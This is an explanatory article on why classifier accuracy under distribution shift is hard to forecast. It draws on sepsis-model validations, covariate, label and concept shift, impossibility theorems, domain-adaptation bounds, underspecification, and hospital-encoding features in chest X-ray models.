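# Why out-of-distribution generalisation of classifiers is hard to predict

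## What does it mean for a classifier to generalise out of distribution?

A classifier is a program that assigns a label to an input, such as "tumour" or "no tumour" to an image of tissue, or "toxic" or "harmless" to an online comment. A machine-learning classifier learns its rule from labelled examples. Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation is its ability to stay accurate on data from a source that did not supply those examples, such as another hospital, a later year or a different camera. Standard practice does not address this ability, because it assumes that training and test data are independent draws from the same distribution. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) points out that real applications can hardly guarantee this.

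One well-documented case is a model that predicts sepsis, a severe and often fatal reaction to infection. The American software vendor Epic Systems built the first version on 405,000 patient encounters from three health systems, according to *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021). Hundreds of hospitals then adopted it. The model is a penalised regression, essentially a weighted sum of entries in the patient's record. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes its weights as static, so every hospital runs the same classifier.

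Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example (here a patient with sepsis) above a random negative one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ordering. At the University of Michigan's hospital, the model's AUROC was 0.63. Part of that drop comes from differences in how the model was evaluated rather than from the move to a new hospital. Epic counted a case as sepsis if the hospital billed it as sepsis, and dated its onset by the clinician's first intervention. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and discarded alerts that came after a clinician had already acted, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

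Five years later, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) made a cleaner comparison in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They scored the same first version at four US health systems, using one definition of sepsis throughout, and its AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. More than 100 organisations were still using that version in August 2025, and each would presumably have liked to know beforehand where in that range its own AUROC would fall. A different tool, Sepsis Watch, kept its strong performance across several health systems, though the review *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression* calls such results uncommon.

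### Domains, and accuracy inside and outside them

A domain is a source of data with its own distribution: one hospital, one country, one year, one dataset. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets with realistic shifts, give each domain $d$ a fixed probability distribution $P_d$ over pairs of an input $x$ and a label $y$. The training data are then a mixture of domains,

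$$P^{\text{train}} = \sum_d q_d^{\text{train}}\, P_d ,$$

and the test data are a mixture with other weights. If a test domain had weight zero in training, the classifier faces a wholly new domain. If the domains are the same and only their shares differ, the literature speaks of subpopulation shift. The domain that supplies the training data is the source domain, and the one where the classifier is to work is the target domain.

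In-distribution (ID) accuracy is accuracy on held-out examples from the training distribution. Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is accuracy on examples from a different distribution, usually a domain not used in training. For example, the training set for the tumour data in WILDS, as *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) describes it, has 302,436 small patches of lymph-node tissue from 30 slides at three hospitals. The ID test set has another 33,560 patches from the same slides, while the OOD test set has 85,054 patches from ten slides at a different hospital. "In-distribution" can therefore be very narrow. Here it means more tissue from slides that also supplied training patches, which is an easier test than new patients at the same three hospitals would be.

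The gap between the two accuracies can overstate how much the shift harms accuracy, because the target examples may be harder for any model. For example, a model might be used to find wheat heads in photographs of fields. Wheat grows more densely in some regions, and densely packed heads are harder to find, even for a model trained on photographs from those regions. Koh and colleagues, who give this example, prefer to train a second model on a mixture that includes some target data, test both models on the same target examples, and take the difference in accuracy. This requires many labelled target examples, so most published gaps are of the simpler kind.

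The sepsis figures are ambiguous in the same way. Epic's second version, which each of the four health systems had tuned on its own past patients, still ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. Tuning should remove much of the mismatch between source and target, so some of the spread in the first version probably also arose because sepsis is harder to predict in some hospitals' patients than in others'. Wong and colleagues found the second version weakest at the two sites that consisted only of tertiary centres, where sepsis was more common and stays were longer.

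### Plain training, features and baselines

The ordinary way to train a classifier is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), called plain training from here on. It picks the classifier $f$ with the lowest average loss on the pooled training examples:

$$\hat f = \arg\min_f \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

The loss $\ell$ increases as the prediction moves further from the true label. The sum runs over all $n$ examples, whichever domain each came from. The user wants a low expected loss on the target domain. Given enough data, the average above approximates this expected loss well if source and target have the same distribution, but it is not guaranteed to if they differ. Many specialised training methods start from this observation.

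A feature is any property of the input that a classifier can use, such as a column in a table of blood tests, a word in a review, or the colour of the background in a photo. Features can also be quantities inside a neural network, which turns its input into successive layers of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a linear classifier fitted on the activations of one layer. If $h(x)$ is the list of activations, the probe computes the score $w \cdot h(x) + b$, and training adjusts the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ but not the network. Probes take little compute to train, and researchers use them to detect properties such as whether a statement in the input is true. A linear classifier can also use features from a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites activations as sums of a few learned features.

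A feature is stable if its relation to the label is the same in the source and target domains, and spurious if it predicts the label in the source through a relation that need not hold in the target. *A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning* (2024) makes nearly the same distinction, calling correlations that persist under the shift causal and those that vary with it spurious. Because the definition depends on both domains, a spurious feature is not necessarily accidental or weak, and it may well be the best predictor in the training data.

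A small numerical model, which Yu and colleagues take from earlier work on invariant learning, shows this exactly. It predicts a number instead of a class, but the same point applies to classifiers. Let a stable feature $X_1$ have variance $E^2$, let the outcome be $Y = X_1 + \text{noise}$ with noise of variance $E^2$, and let a second feature be a consequence of the outcome, $X_2 = Y + \text{noise}$ with noise of variance 1. The value of $E$ differs between domains. The best linear prediction of $Y$ from $X_1$ alone has slope 1 in every domain, but the best prediction from both features puts weight $1/(1+E^2)$ on $X_1$ and $E^2/(1+E^2)$ on $X_2$. Both weights are 0.5 when $E=1$, but when $E=3$ they are 0.1 on $X_1$ and 0.9 on $X_2$. A model fitted by plain training in the domain with $E=3$ therefore relies almost wholly on $X_2$, and its weights are right for that domain but wrong for the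 one with $E=1$.

A feature selector is any rule for choosing which features a classifier may use. It may be designed to find causes of the label, for example, or features that behave similarly across several source domains. Its result means little without a simple baseline for comparison, such as using all the features or those most correlated with the label. Suppose a selector keeps 20 of 200 features and the resulting classifier reaches 80% accuracy at a new hospital. If a classifier using all 200 would have reached 83%, the selection lowered accuracy. When the task is to forecast accuracy, the simple baseline is ID accuracy alone.

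### Three kinds of shift

The joint distribution of inputs and labels, $P(X,Y)$, factors as $P(X)\,P(Y \mid X)$ or as $P(Y)\,P(X \mid Y)$. In the usual classification of shifts, each type of shift changes one factor and leaves the other factor in the same product fixed, as set out in works such as *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) and *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025).

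| Kind of shift | Changes | Stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | $P(X)$ | $P(Y \mid X)$ | A new hospital stains its tissue slides differently; tumour is still tumour. |
| Label shift (prior probability shift) | $P(Y)$ | $P(X \mid Y)$ | An illness becomes more common in winter; its symptoms are the same. |
| Concept shift | $P(Y \mid X)$ | $P(X)$, in the pure case | A hospital adopts a new definition of sepsis, and the same patient record gets a different label. |

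Real target distributions mix these kinds of shift. Sepsis occurred in 2.2% of encounters at one of the four health systems and in 7.1% at another, and the patients also differed in other ways. Benchmark designers can rule out one kind of shift. For example, the tumour test sets contain equal numbers of tumour and normal patches at every stage, so a change in label frequency cannot explain a loss of accuracy there.

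The three kinds differ in whether they can turn a useful feature into a harmful one. Label shift cannot reverse what a feature indicates. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(Y=1 \mid x)}{P(Y=0 \mid x)} = \frac{P(x \mid Y=1)}{P(x \mid Y=0)} \times \frac{P(Y=1)}{P(Y=0)},$$

and only the last fraction moves. A fever that raised the odds of illness fivefold still does so. AUROC does not change at all, because it compares positives with negatives and ignores how many there are of each. The damage is to the cut-off. Take an alarm that catches 60% of sepsis cases and wrongly flags 12% of other patients. Where 7.1% of patients have sepsis, about 28% of its alarms are right; where 2.2% have it, about 10% are.

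Concept shift can reverse the relationship between a feature and the label. In the extreme case, every label is swapped in the target domain, so the more accurate a classifier was on the source, the less accurate it is on the target. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls concept shift the hardest kind of shift for any inductive model, since no method can be robust to arbitrary changes in how inputs relate to labels.

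Covariate shift can make a classifier less accurate even though $P(Y \mid X)$ stays fixed for the complete input. The ideal prediction for each input does not change, so a classifier that had learned the ideal rule everywhere would still make the ideal predictions. But actual classifiers learn a rule that works where the training data lie, often from only part of the input, and the relation between that part and the label can change even when the relation between the whole input and the label does not. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) uses the standard example of telling cows from camels. Suppose that in the source domain 90% of cows stand on grass and 90% of camels stand on sand. The rule "grass means cow, sand means camel" is then right 90% of the time. In a target domain where only 20% of cows stand on grass and 20% of camels stand on sand, the same rule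 is right 20% of the time, far less often than random guessing. This is covariate shift for the whole photo, because a photo of a cow on sand shows a cow in both domains, even though $P(Y \mid \text{background})$ has flipped.

A useful feature becomes harmful when its relation to the label changes, however the shift in the full input is classified. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) assumes that some features keep their relation to the label across domains while others lose it. Features that reveal which domain an example comes from are a common source of this problem.

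### Three forecasts that are easy to confuse

"Predicting transfer" can mean at least three things. One is forecasting a single classifier's level of performance on new data. For example, a hospital about to install a sepsis model wants to know how accurate it will be on the hospital's own patients. The natural way to judge such a forecast is by its error, in percentage points or in AUROC.

A developer with several candidate classifiers, or several ways of training one, wants to know which will do best on the target. This requires forecasting a ranking, which can succeed even when a forecast of accuracy fails. If two classifiers score 95% and 92% in the source and 75% and 72% in the target, their source accuracies give the correct ranking but overestimate each target accuracy by 20 points. Conversely, a forecast accurate to within three points is good enough for many decisions about one classifier,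 but too imprecise to choose between two that are one point apart. Yu and colleagues similarly distinguish judging whether a given model is usable from selecting the best of several.

The third forecast is about which individual features will keep their predictive value. Getting this right does not settle the other two forecasts. A classifier can transfer well even though some of its features fail, if the others outweigh them, and a perfectly stable feature may be so weakly predictive that a classifier using only that feature performs poorly everywhere. A claim to have found the features that generalise is a forecast of this third kind. An improvement in OOD accuracy supports it only indirectly, because the gain may have come from something else, such as using fewer features.

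The data available to the forecaster also matters. Yu and colleagues sort methods by whether they have access to labelled target examples, only unlabelled target inputs, or no target data. With labelled examples, one can measure accuracy directly, which is testing rather than forecasting. Choosing features or models using target labels is oracle selection. It gives an upper bound on what a selector could achieve, but it can't serve as a forecast because it requires the labels.

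### Detecting an unusual input is a different task

OOD generalisation is easily confused with OOD detection, which has a large literature of its own. OOD detection means deciding whether a single input comes from a different distribution than the training data, usually to raise an alarm or withhold a prediction. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the example of a classifier trained on cats and dogs that receives a picture of an airplane. Neither label is correct, so the classifier cannot generalise to this input, and the only useful response is to detect it. The classifier may even label the airplane with high confidence if the picture contains the features that separate cats from dogs.

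Success at detecting out-of-distribution inputs does not imply success at classifying them, or the reverse. A tissue slide with an unfamiliar stain is unusual, but a good tumour classifier may still label it correctly. Under pure concept shift, the distribution of inputs stays the same while their correct labels change, so a detector finds nothing unusual even though the classifier mislabels some inputs. Research on both tasks reports AUROC, which adds to the confusion. The positives in Li and colleagues' AUROC are inputs from outside the training distribution, whereas those for a sepsis model are patients with sepsis. An AUROC of 0.9 for a detector is therefore no evidence about how accurately the classifier labels the inputs that the detector flags.

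## Why can training-domain data not settle how a classifier will transfer?

Labelled examples from the source domain show how features relate to the label only in that domain, no matter how many a developer collects. Philosophers of science call this underdetermination, which means that the same data fit several incompatible hypotheses. Here the hypotheses are target domains, and a classifier can be accurate in one and nearly always wrong in another.

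### One source, three targets

Suppose a task has two equally common labels and two yes-or-no features. The stable feature matches the label in 85% of cases in every domain. The spurious feature matches it in 95% of cases in the source domain. Within each label, errors in the two features are independent.

The best source classifier adds up the evidence from the two features. Write $s = 1$ if the stable feature points to label 1 and $s = -1$ if it points to label 0, and define $c$ in the same way for the spurious feature. The stable feature is right 0.85/0.15 = 5.67 times as often as it is wrong, and the spurious feature 0.95/0.05 = 19 times as often. Bayes' rule then gives the log-odds of label 1:

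$$\ln\frac{P(Y=1\mid s,c)}{P(Y=0\mid s,c)} = s\,\ln 5.67 + c\,\ln 19 \approx 1.73\,s + 2.94\,c .$$

Because 2.94 is larger than 1.73, the sum always has the sign of $c$. The best source classifier therefore follows the spurious feature in every case, and the stable feature changes only the classifier's confidence. When the two features disagree, the spurious one is right 77% of the time. A classifier that follows the spurious feature has an ID accuracy of 95%, against 85% for one that follows the stable feature, so a developer who chooses by ID accuracy will choose the first.

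Its accuracy in a target domain equals the rate at which the spurious feature agrees with the label there:

| Agreement of the spurious feature with the label in the target | Accuracy of the best source classifier | Accuracy when following the stable feature | Best achievable accuracy in the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 97% | 85% | 97% |
| 85% | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| 10% | 10% | 85% | 90%, by reversing the spurious feature |

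All three targets are compatible with the same source data. In 10,000 source examples, we expect both features to be right in 8,075, only the spurious one in 1,425, only the stable one in 425, and neither in 75. The target's agreement rate does not affect these numbers. More source data would bring the observed proportions closer to the expected ones, and cross-validation, which repeatedly sets aside part of the training data as a test, would only reuse the same examples.

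Data from several source domains can help. If the spurious feature agreed with the label in 95% of cases at one hospital and 80% at another, a developer would see that the relation varies. Invariant feature sets apply this idea by keeping only features whose relation to the label is the same in every source domain. But the rates at two hospitals do not determine the rate at a third, and a feature whose relation to the label was the same at both may still change there.

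### Unlabelled target data leave the same gap

A hospital usually has its own patients' records long before it has reliable labels for them. In the example, unlabelled target data reveal how often the two features agree with each other. In the source they agree in 81.5% of cases (0.95 × 0.85 + 0.05 × 0.15). Suppose that they agree in only 22% of cases in the target. Something has clearly changed, and there are at least two explanations:

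- The first feature still agrees with the label in 85% of cases, and the second now does so in 10%. The best source classifier has an accuracy of 10%.
- The second feature still agrees with the label in 95% of cases, and the first now does so in about 19%. The best source classifier has an accuracy of 95%.

In both cases every combination of feature values is equally frequent, so even unlimited unlabelled examples could not distinguish the two. They differ only in which feature is stable.

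Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, assume that a forecaster knows exactly the joint distribution of inputs and labels in the source, $p_s(x,y)$, and the distribution of inputs in the target, $p_t(x)$. This is more than any real forecaster knows. They place no restriction on the classifier, and prove that target accuracy is identifiable if and only if this knowledge, together with any assumptions about the shift, leaves exactly one possibility for $p_t(y\mid x)$, the relation between inputs and labels in the target.

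In one direction of the proof, only one $p_t(y\mid x)$ is possible, so the forecaster knows the complete target distribution and can compute any classifier's error from it.

For the other direction, suppose that two relations, $p_1(y\mid x)$ and $p_2(y\mid x)$, are both possible, and that they differ on inputs that occur in the target. Garg and colleagues construct a classifier $f$ that does as badly as possible under the first relation compared with the second. Where $p_1$ gives label 1 a higher probability than $p_2$ does, $f$ predicts 0. Where $p_1$ gives it a lower probability, $f$ predicts 1. At each such input, the error of $f$ is larger under $p_1$ by the difference between the two probabilities, so that overall

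$$\text{error}_1(f)-\text{error}_2(f)=\int \big|\,p_1(1\mid x)-p_2(1\mid x)\,\big|\;p_t(x)\,dx \;>\;0 .$$

The same training-domain data is compatible with two different error rates on the target domain, so no method can compute the correct one from that data alone. One paper concludes that identifying a classifier's accuracy on the target is in general as hard as identifying the best classifier for it.

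The theorem shows that at least one classifier's accuracy is unidentifiable. Another classifier's error may be the same under every remaining possibility, in which case it can still be forecast.

Another example from the paper shows that a classifier's target error can remain unknown even when there are only a few candidate shifts. In a version with a blood test and numbers added here for illustration, the measurement follows a bell curve centred on −1 in healthy source patients and another centred on +1 in ill ones, each with variance 1, and half of the source patients are ill. In the target, 90% of the measurements follow the lower curve and 10% the upper one. Under label shift, each curve still belongs to its own group, so 10% of the target's patients are ill. Under covariate shift, a patient with a given measurement is as likely to be ill as before, and about 28% are ill. A classifier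 that always answers "healthy" therefore has an error of 10% or about 28%, and we cannot tell which from the measurements alone. The paper states that the two errors differ for every classifier, which is slightly too strong, because a cut-off at zero has an error of 16% under either shift. The impossibility result still holds, since it needs only one classifier for which the errors differ.

### A bound with one unknown term

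If target error cannot be computed, perhaps it can at least be bounded. The classical attempt is by Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be the set of classifiers that a training method can return, and let $\varepsilon_S(h)$ and $\varepsilon_T(h)$ be the error of classifier $h$ in the source and the target. Then, for every $h$ in $\mathcal{H}$,

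$$\varepsilon_T(h)\;\le\;\varepsilon_S(h)+\tfrac12\,d(S,T)+\lambda .$$

A further term, left out here, accounts for estimating the divergence from a finite sample. The divergence $d(S,T)$ measures how differently pairs of classifiers behave in the two domains. For any two classifiers in $\mathcal{H}$, take the rate at which their predictions disagree in the source and the rate at which they disagree in the target. Half the divergence is the largest difference between those two rates over all pairs. The last term is the joint error,

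$$\lambda=\min_{h\in\mathcal{H}}\big[\varepsilon_S(h)+\varepsilon_T(h)\big],$$

the combined error of the single classifier $h^*$ that does best in both domains together.

The proof applies the triangle inequality twice. The target error of $h$ is at most the target error of $h^*$ plus the rate at which $h$ and $h^*$ disagree in the target. This target disagreement rate is at most the source disagreement rate plus half the divergence, and the source disagreement rate is at most $\varepsilon_S(h)+\varepsilon_S(h^*)$. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

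Estimating the first term requires only source labels. Estimating the divergence requires no labels, since one can count disagreements between two classifiers without knowing which is right. In practice, one estimates a divergence of this kind by training another classifier to distinguish source inputs from target inputs; the more accurate it is, the further apart the domains are. But $\lambda$ includes $\varepsilon_T(h^*)$, the error of $h^*$ on the target domain, and measuring that requires target labels.

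The two explanations of the 22% agreement rate give different bounds only because they give different values of $\lambda$. Let $\mathcal{H}$ contain four rules: follow either feature, or reverse either feature. For the best source classifier, $\varepsilon_S$ is 5% and half the divergence is 59.5% under both explanations. If the spurious feature changed, $\lambda$ is 30%, the bound is 94.5%, and the true target error is 90%. If the other feature changed, $\lambda$ is 10%, the bound is 74.5%, and the true error is 5%. Even a forecaster who knew $\lambda$ would have learned little in the second case, because the bound is a worst-case guarantee and can be far above the actual error.

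The bound is more useful when the domains are close. In the target where the spurious feature agrees with the label 97% of the time, the bound is 5% + 1.4% + 8% = 14.4%, while the true error is 3%. But a forecaster would still have to assume the value of $\lambda$, here 8%. Ben-David and colleagues consider a small $\lambda$ the most relevant case, and there is often good reason to expect one. In their example of a spam filter for a new user, people broadly agree on what counts as spam.

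Without target labels, a learner cannot replace the assumption about $\lambda$ with covariate shift alone, which assumes that the correct label for a given input is the same everywhere. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) shows that covariate shift does not guarantee success unless the two input distributions are also similar and some available classifier has a low error in both domains. The paper also considers a popular remedy, giving more weight to source examples that resemble the target's inputs. For some pairs of tasks that look identical in the available data, this reweighting greatly improves the result in one and badly damages it in the other.

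### Classifiers that tie in the source

In the 85%/95% example, the source data clearly favour one classifier, even if it is the wrong one for some targets, but source data often favour no single classifier. Suppose the spurious feature also agreed with the label in 85% of source cases. A classifier that follows the stable feature and one that follows the spurious feature would then have equal ID accuracy, and small chance differences in training could decide which one a developer gets. In the target where the spurious feature agrees with the label 10% of the time, the first would be 85% accurate and the second 10%.

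*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many classifiers that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain. The paper distinguishes this from structural conflict, in which a classifier must use a spurious feature to perform well in the training domain.

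To see how much models that tie on in-distribution (ID) data can differ under shift, researchers trained the same model many times, changing only the random seed, which determines chance elements such as the initial weights. They compared the copies on the usual ID test and on stress tests, which are test sets built to probe a particular kind of shift. Fifty copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test photos from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, but their accuracies differed much more on some artificially corrupted versions of such photos. Thirty copies of BiT, a larger image model first trained on a much bigger collection, showed the same pattern.

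The result was similar for text. The researchers tested 100 fine-tuned copies of the language model BERT, which were about equally good at judging whether one sentence follows from another. A stress test called HANS includes pairs that share their words but differ in meaning, such as "the judge thanked the clerk" and "the clerk thanked the judge". A classifier that relies on shared words gets these wrong, and the copies varied widely in how often they made this mistake. In a medical test, networks that grade eye disease from photos of the retina differed more from one another on images from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test set.

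Models other than neural networks can also show this variation. The same paper reports an experiment with 1,000 polygenic scores, which are weighted sums of genetic variants that predict a trait. The scores differed in which of several closely correlated variants they included. The correlation between a score's performance in the population it was built for and its performance in another population was only 0.135, where 1 would mean a perfect match and 0 no relation. Choosing the score with the best ID result would therefore have been only slightly better than choosing at random.

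These experiments date from 2020, and the differences may be larger or smaller in current models. But whatever their architecture, if two classifiers score the same on every ID test, those tests cannot be used to predict which of them will transfer.

### Why training favours simple features

Training may put weight on a spurious feature even when a perfectly reliable one is available. In a 2020 analysis that Garg and colleagues summarise, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur identify two reasons why this happens in linear classifiers.

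One reason a classifier may rely on a spurious feature is geometric. Many training methods tend towards the boundary that leaves the widest margin between the two classes. Suppose that the spurious feature agrees with the label in 950 of 1,000 training examples. The other 50 are a small sample, so few of them lie close to the boundary. The classifier can then use the spurious feature to widen the margin for the 950 and still classify the 50 correctly. With more examples of the rare kind, some would lie closer to the boundary, and relying on the spurious feature would be more likely to misclassify them.

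The other reason is that training stops after a finite number of steps. A common way to fit a linear classifier is to start with all weights at zero and adjust them step by step to reduce the loss. If the label and features are coded as +1 or −1, the first step with the usual logistic loss changes each weight in proportion to the average product of its feature and the label. That average is 1 for a perfectly reliable feature and 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 for a spurious feature that agrees with the label 95% of the time. After one step, the spurious feature has nine-tenths of the weight of the perfect one. Further training reduces its relative weight only slowly, because examples that the classifier already gets right with confidence have little effect on the loss.

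Among the features that fit the training data, deep networks tend to rely on those that are easiest to compute from the raw input, which is known as simplicity bias or shortcut learning. The colour of a background is easier to extract from pixels than the shape of an animal, so a network trained to recognise cows may learn to detect green backgrounds before it learns the shape of a cow, even if shape is the more reliable guide. This bias helps to predict which features a network will use, but not whether they will transfer, because easily computed features can be stable or unstable across domains. For example, colour may be both easy to compute and stable when the task is to recognise ripe tomatoes.

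### What assumptions can restore

The impossibility results concern shifts about which one assumes nothing. A forecaster who can rule out most shifts is in a much better position, and Garg and colleagues give the formulas for two standard cases. Under covariate shift, provided that every target input could also have occurred in the source, the target error is a weighted average of source errors:

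$$\text{error}_T(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \text{source}}\!\left[\frac{p_t(x)}{p_s(x)}\,\mathbf{1}\{f(x)\neq y\}\right].$$

The weight is large for inputs that are more common in the target than in the source. Under label shift, the ratio of label frequencies, $p_t(y)/p_s(y)$, replaces the ratio of input frequencies.

Under label shift, one can estimate how often each label occurs in the target without target labels. The sepsis alarm described earlier catches 60% of cases and wrongly flags 12% of other patients. If both rates hold at a new hospital where a share $\pi$ of patients have sepsis, the alarm will flag a share $0.60\,\pi+0.12\,(1-\pi)$ of all patients. If it flags 15.4%, the hospital can solve for $\pi$ and get about 7.1%. The alarm's error is then 0.071 × 40% + 0.929 × 12%, or about 14%. But if the new hospital also treats sicker patients, so that the alarm wrongly flags 14% of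 those without sepsis, the same calculation gives a wrong answer, and the hospital cannot detect the mistake from the flagged share.

The two-feature example works in the same way. If the forecaster knows that the first feature is right 85% of the time in the target, and that the features err independently within each label, then an agreement rate of 22% means the second feature is right 10% of the time, and the forecast of 10% accuracy is exact. Garg and colleagues' own method forecasts accuracy from the share of target examples on which the classifier is sufficiently confident. It also depends on an assumption, which is that a confidence threshold fitted on the source still fits the target.

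### Bounds from partial causal knowledge

A forecaster often knows something about how the source and target domains differ, but not enough to predict the target error exactly. For example, a hospital's staff may know that their scanner differs from the one used for the source data, and that the disease affects tissue in the same way everywhere. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025) shows how to turn such knowledge into a bound on the target error. The forecaster supplies a causal diagram, in which arrows run from each variable to the variables it directly influences, and marks the variables whose mechanisms may differ between domains. All other mechanisms are assumed to be the same in both. The method then finds the highest target error that a given classifier has under any causal model that fits both the source data and the diagram.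 With enough data, this bound is tight, meaning that no smaller number would hold for all of these models.

In the 85%/95% example, the diagram would mark the spurious feature's mechanism as changeable and the stable feature's as shared. A classifier that follows the stable feature would then have an error of exactly 15% in the new domain. One that follows the spurious feature could have any error up to 100%, even given both the source data and the diagram.

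The authors' own example has more structure. Ten binary causes and one hidden factor determine the label. A variable $W$ almost reveals the hidden factor in the two source domains, but its mechanism may change. Another variable, $Z$, is a consequence of the label: it copies the label 90% of the time and $W$ otherwise, in every domain. Three classifiers have these errors:

| Features used | Source 1 | Source 2 | One chosen target | Worst compatible target |
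|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ten causes and $W$ | 1% | 4% | 49% | about 90% |
| The ten causes only | 20% | 20% | 20% | about 20% |
| $Z$ only | 3% | 5% | 4% | about 5% |

The first classifier is the most accurate in both sources but the least accurate in the target. The third uses no causes of the label, yet it has the highest worst-case accuracy because the mechanism behind $Z$ is shared across domains. Using only causes would have lowered accuracy by 15 points here.

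Two sources can also complement each other. In a smaller example from the same work, the target shares the mechanism for the label with one source and the mechanism for the input with the other. A classifier with errors of about 11% and 6% in the two sources has an error of at most about 18% in any compatible target, which is still far better than chance.

Jalaldoust and colleagues also tried the method on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which the task is to tell high digits from low ones. Colour agrees with the label in 90% of cases in one source domain and 80% in the other, but may relate to it in any way in the target domain. The worst-case error was about 95% for plain training, 90% for group distributionally robust optimisation and 65% for invariant risk minimisation. All three did worse than guessing, although the last two are designed for domain shift. Their own training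 method, which searches for the classifier with the lowest worst-case error, reached about 25%. They note that the comparison is uneven, because only their method had access to the diagram. A much simpler baseline, a classifier trained on greyscale images, also had a worst-case error of 25%, so removing colour is enough once one knows that it is the unstable feature.

The diagram for Colored MNIST is certain because researchers coloured the digits themselves. For hospital records, someone has to draw it from knowledge of how patients, staff and machines produce the data. If that person wrongly treats a mechanism as shared between domains, the true error can exceed the bound.

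## How do features that encode the domain mislead a classifier?

Colour misleads classifiers on Colored MNIST because researchers deliberately correlated it with the label. A similar correlation can arise by accident in data pooled from several hospitals. If a disease is more common at some hospitals than others, and a property of the images, such as the brand of scanner, reveals which hospital an image came from, then that property predicts the disease in the pooled data. This can happen even if the property is unrelated to the disease within each hospital. A feature like this, which reveals the domain an example comes from, is a domain-encoding feature.

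### Two hospitals with different disease rates

Suppose hospitals A and B each contribute 1,000 patients. The disease affects 40% of patients at A and 5% at B:

| | Ill | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 400 | 600 |
| Hospital B | 50 | 950 |

A classifier that detects only hospital A's scanner, and no signs of the disease, could flag every patient from A. It would catch 400 of the 450 ill patients, a sensitivity of 0.889, and clear 950 of the 1,550 healthy ones, a specificity of 0.613. If we draw one ill and one healthy patient at random, the ill one comes from A and the healthy one from B in 54.5% of draws. In another 41.2%, both come from the same hospital and their scores tie, which counts as half. The AUROC on the pooled data is therefore 0.75. Within each hospital, every patient gets the same score, so the AUROC is 0.5. It is also 0.5 in any third hospital where the scanner is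 unrelated to illness.

Real classifiers mix such a feature with medical evidence. Add a blood test that is positive in 70% of ill and 30% of healthy patients at every hospital. A positive result instead of a negative one multiplies the odds of illness by 5.4, while coming from A instead of B multiplies them by 12.7. The best classifier for the pooled data therefore gives a patient from A with a negative test a 22% chance of illness, and a patient from B with a positive test only 11%. Its AUROC depends on where one measures it:

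| Test data | Blood test only | Blood test and scanner |
|---|---|---|
| A and B pooled | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| A alone, or B alone | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Third hospital, every scanner like A's | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Third hospital, half the scanners like A's, assigned regardless of illness | 0.70 | 0.60 |

The scanner raises the pooled AUROC by 0.13 without improving the ranking of patients within either hospital. In the first kind of third hospital, the only harm is that a developer who expected an AUROC of 0.83 gets 0.70. In the second kind, the classifier also performs worse than one trained without information about the scanner.

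### Chest X-rays from three hospital systems

The historical example is *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), which used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but in only 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of those from Indiana. Part of this difference arose because the program that labelled the Mount Sinai images from their written reports counted pneumonia more liberally.

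Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify which hospital system an image came from. It was right for 99.95% of NIH images, 99.98% of Mount Sinai images and 95.59% of Indiana images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left and right. Masking the token would not have solved the problem. When they divided each of 100 NIH images into 49 regions, they found an average of 36 regions per image that were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty.

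The pneumonia network trained on NIH and Mount Sinai data together had an AUROC of 0.931 on new images from the same two sources and 0.815 on images from Indiana. Its AUROC was 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. Ranking patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate gave an AUROC of 0.861 on the pooled test set, so most of the pooled network's apparent skill could be matched without using the images.

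Networks trained on only one source did no better in Indiana than the pooled network, with AUROCs of 0.725 (NIH) and 0.756 (Mount Sinai), so the Indiana result is not evidence that pooling made the network transfer worse. Pooling mainly made the forecast less accurate, since the two within-hospital figures were much closer to the Indiana result than the pooled figure was.

To isolate the effect of disease rates, Zech and colleagues drew five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each source. Overall prevalence was always 5%, but they varied how the cases divided between the two:

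| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUROC, same two sources | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

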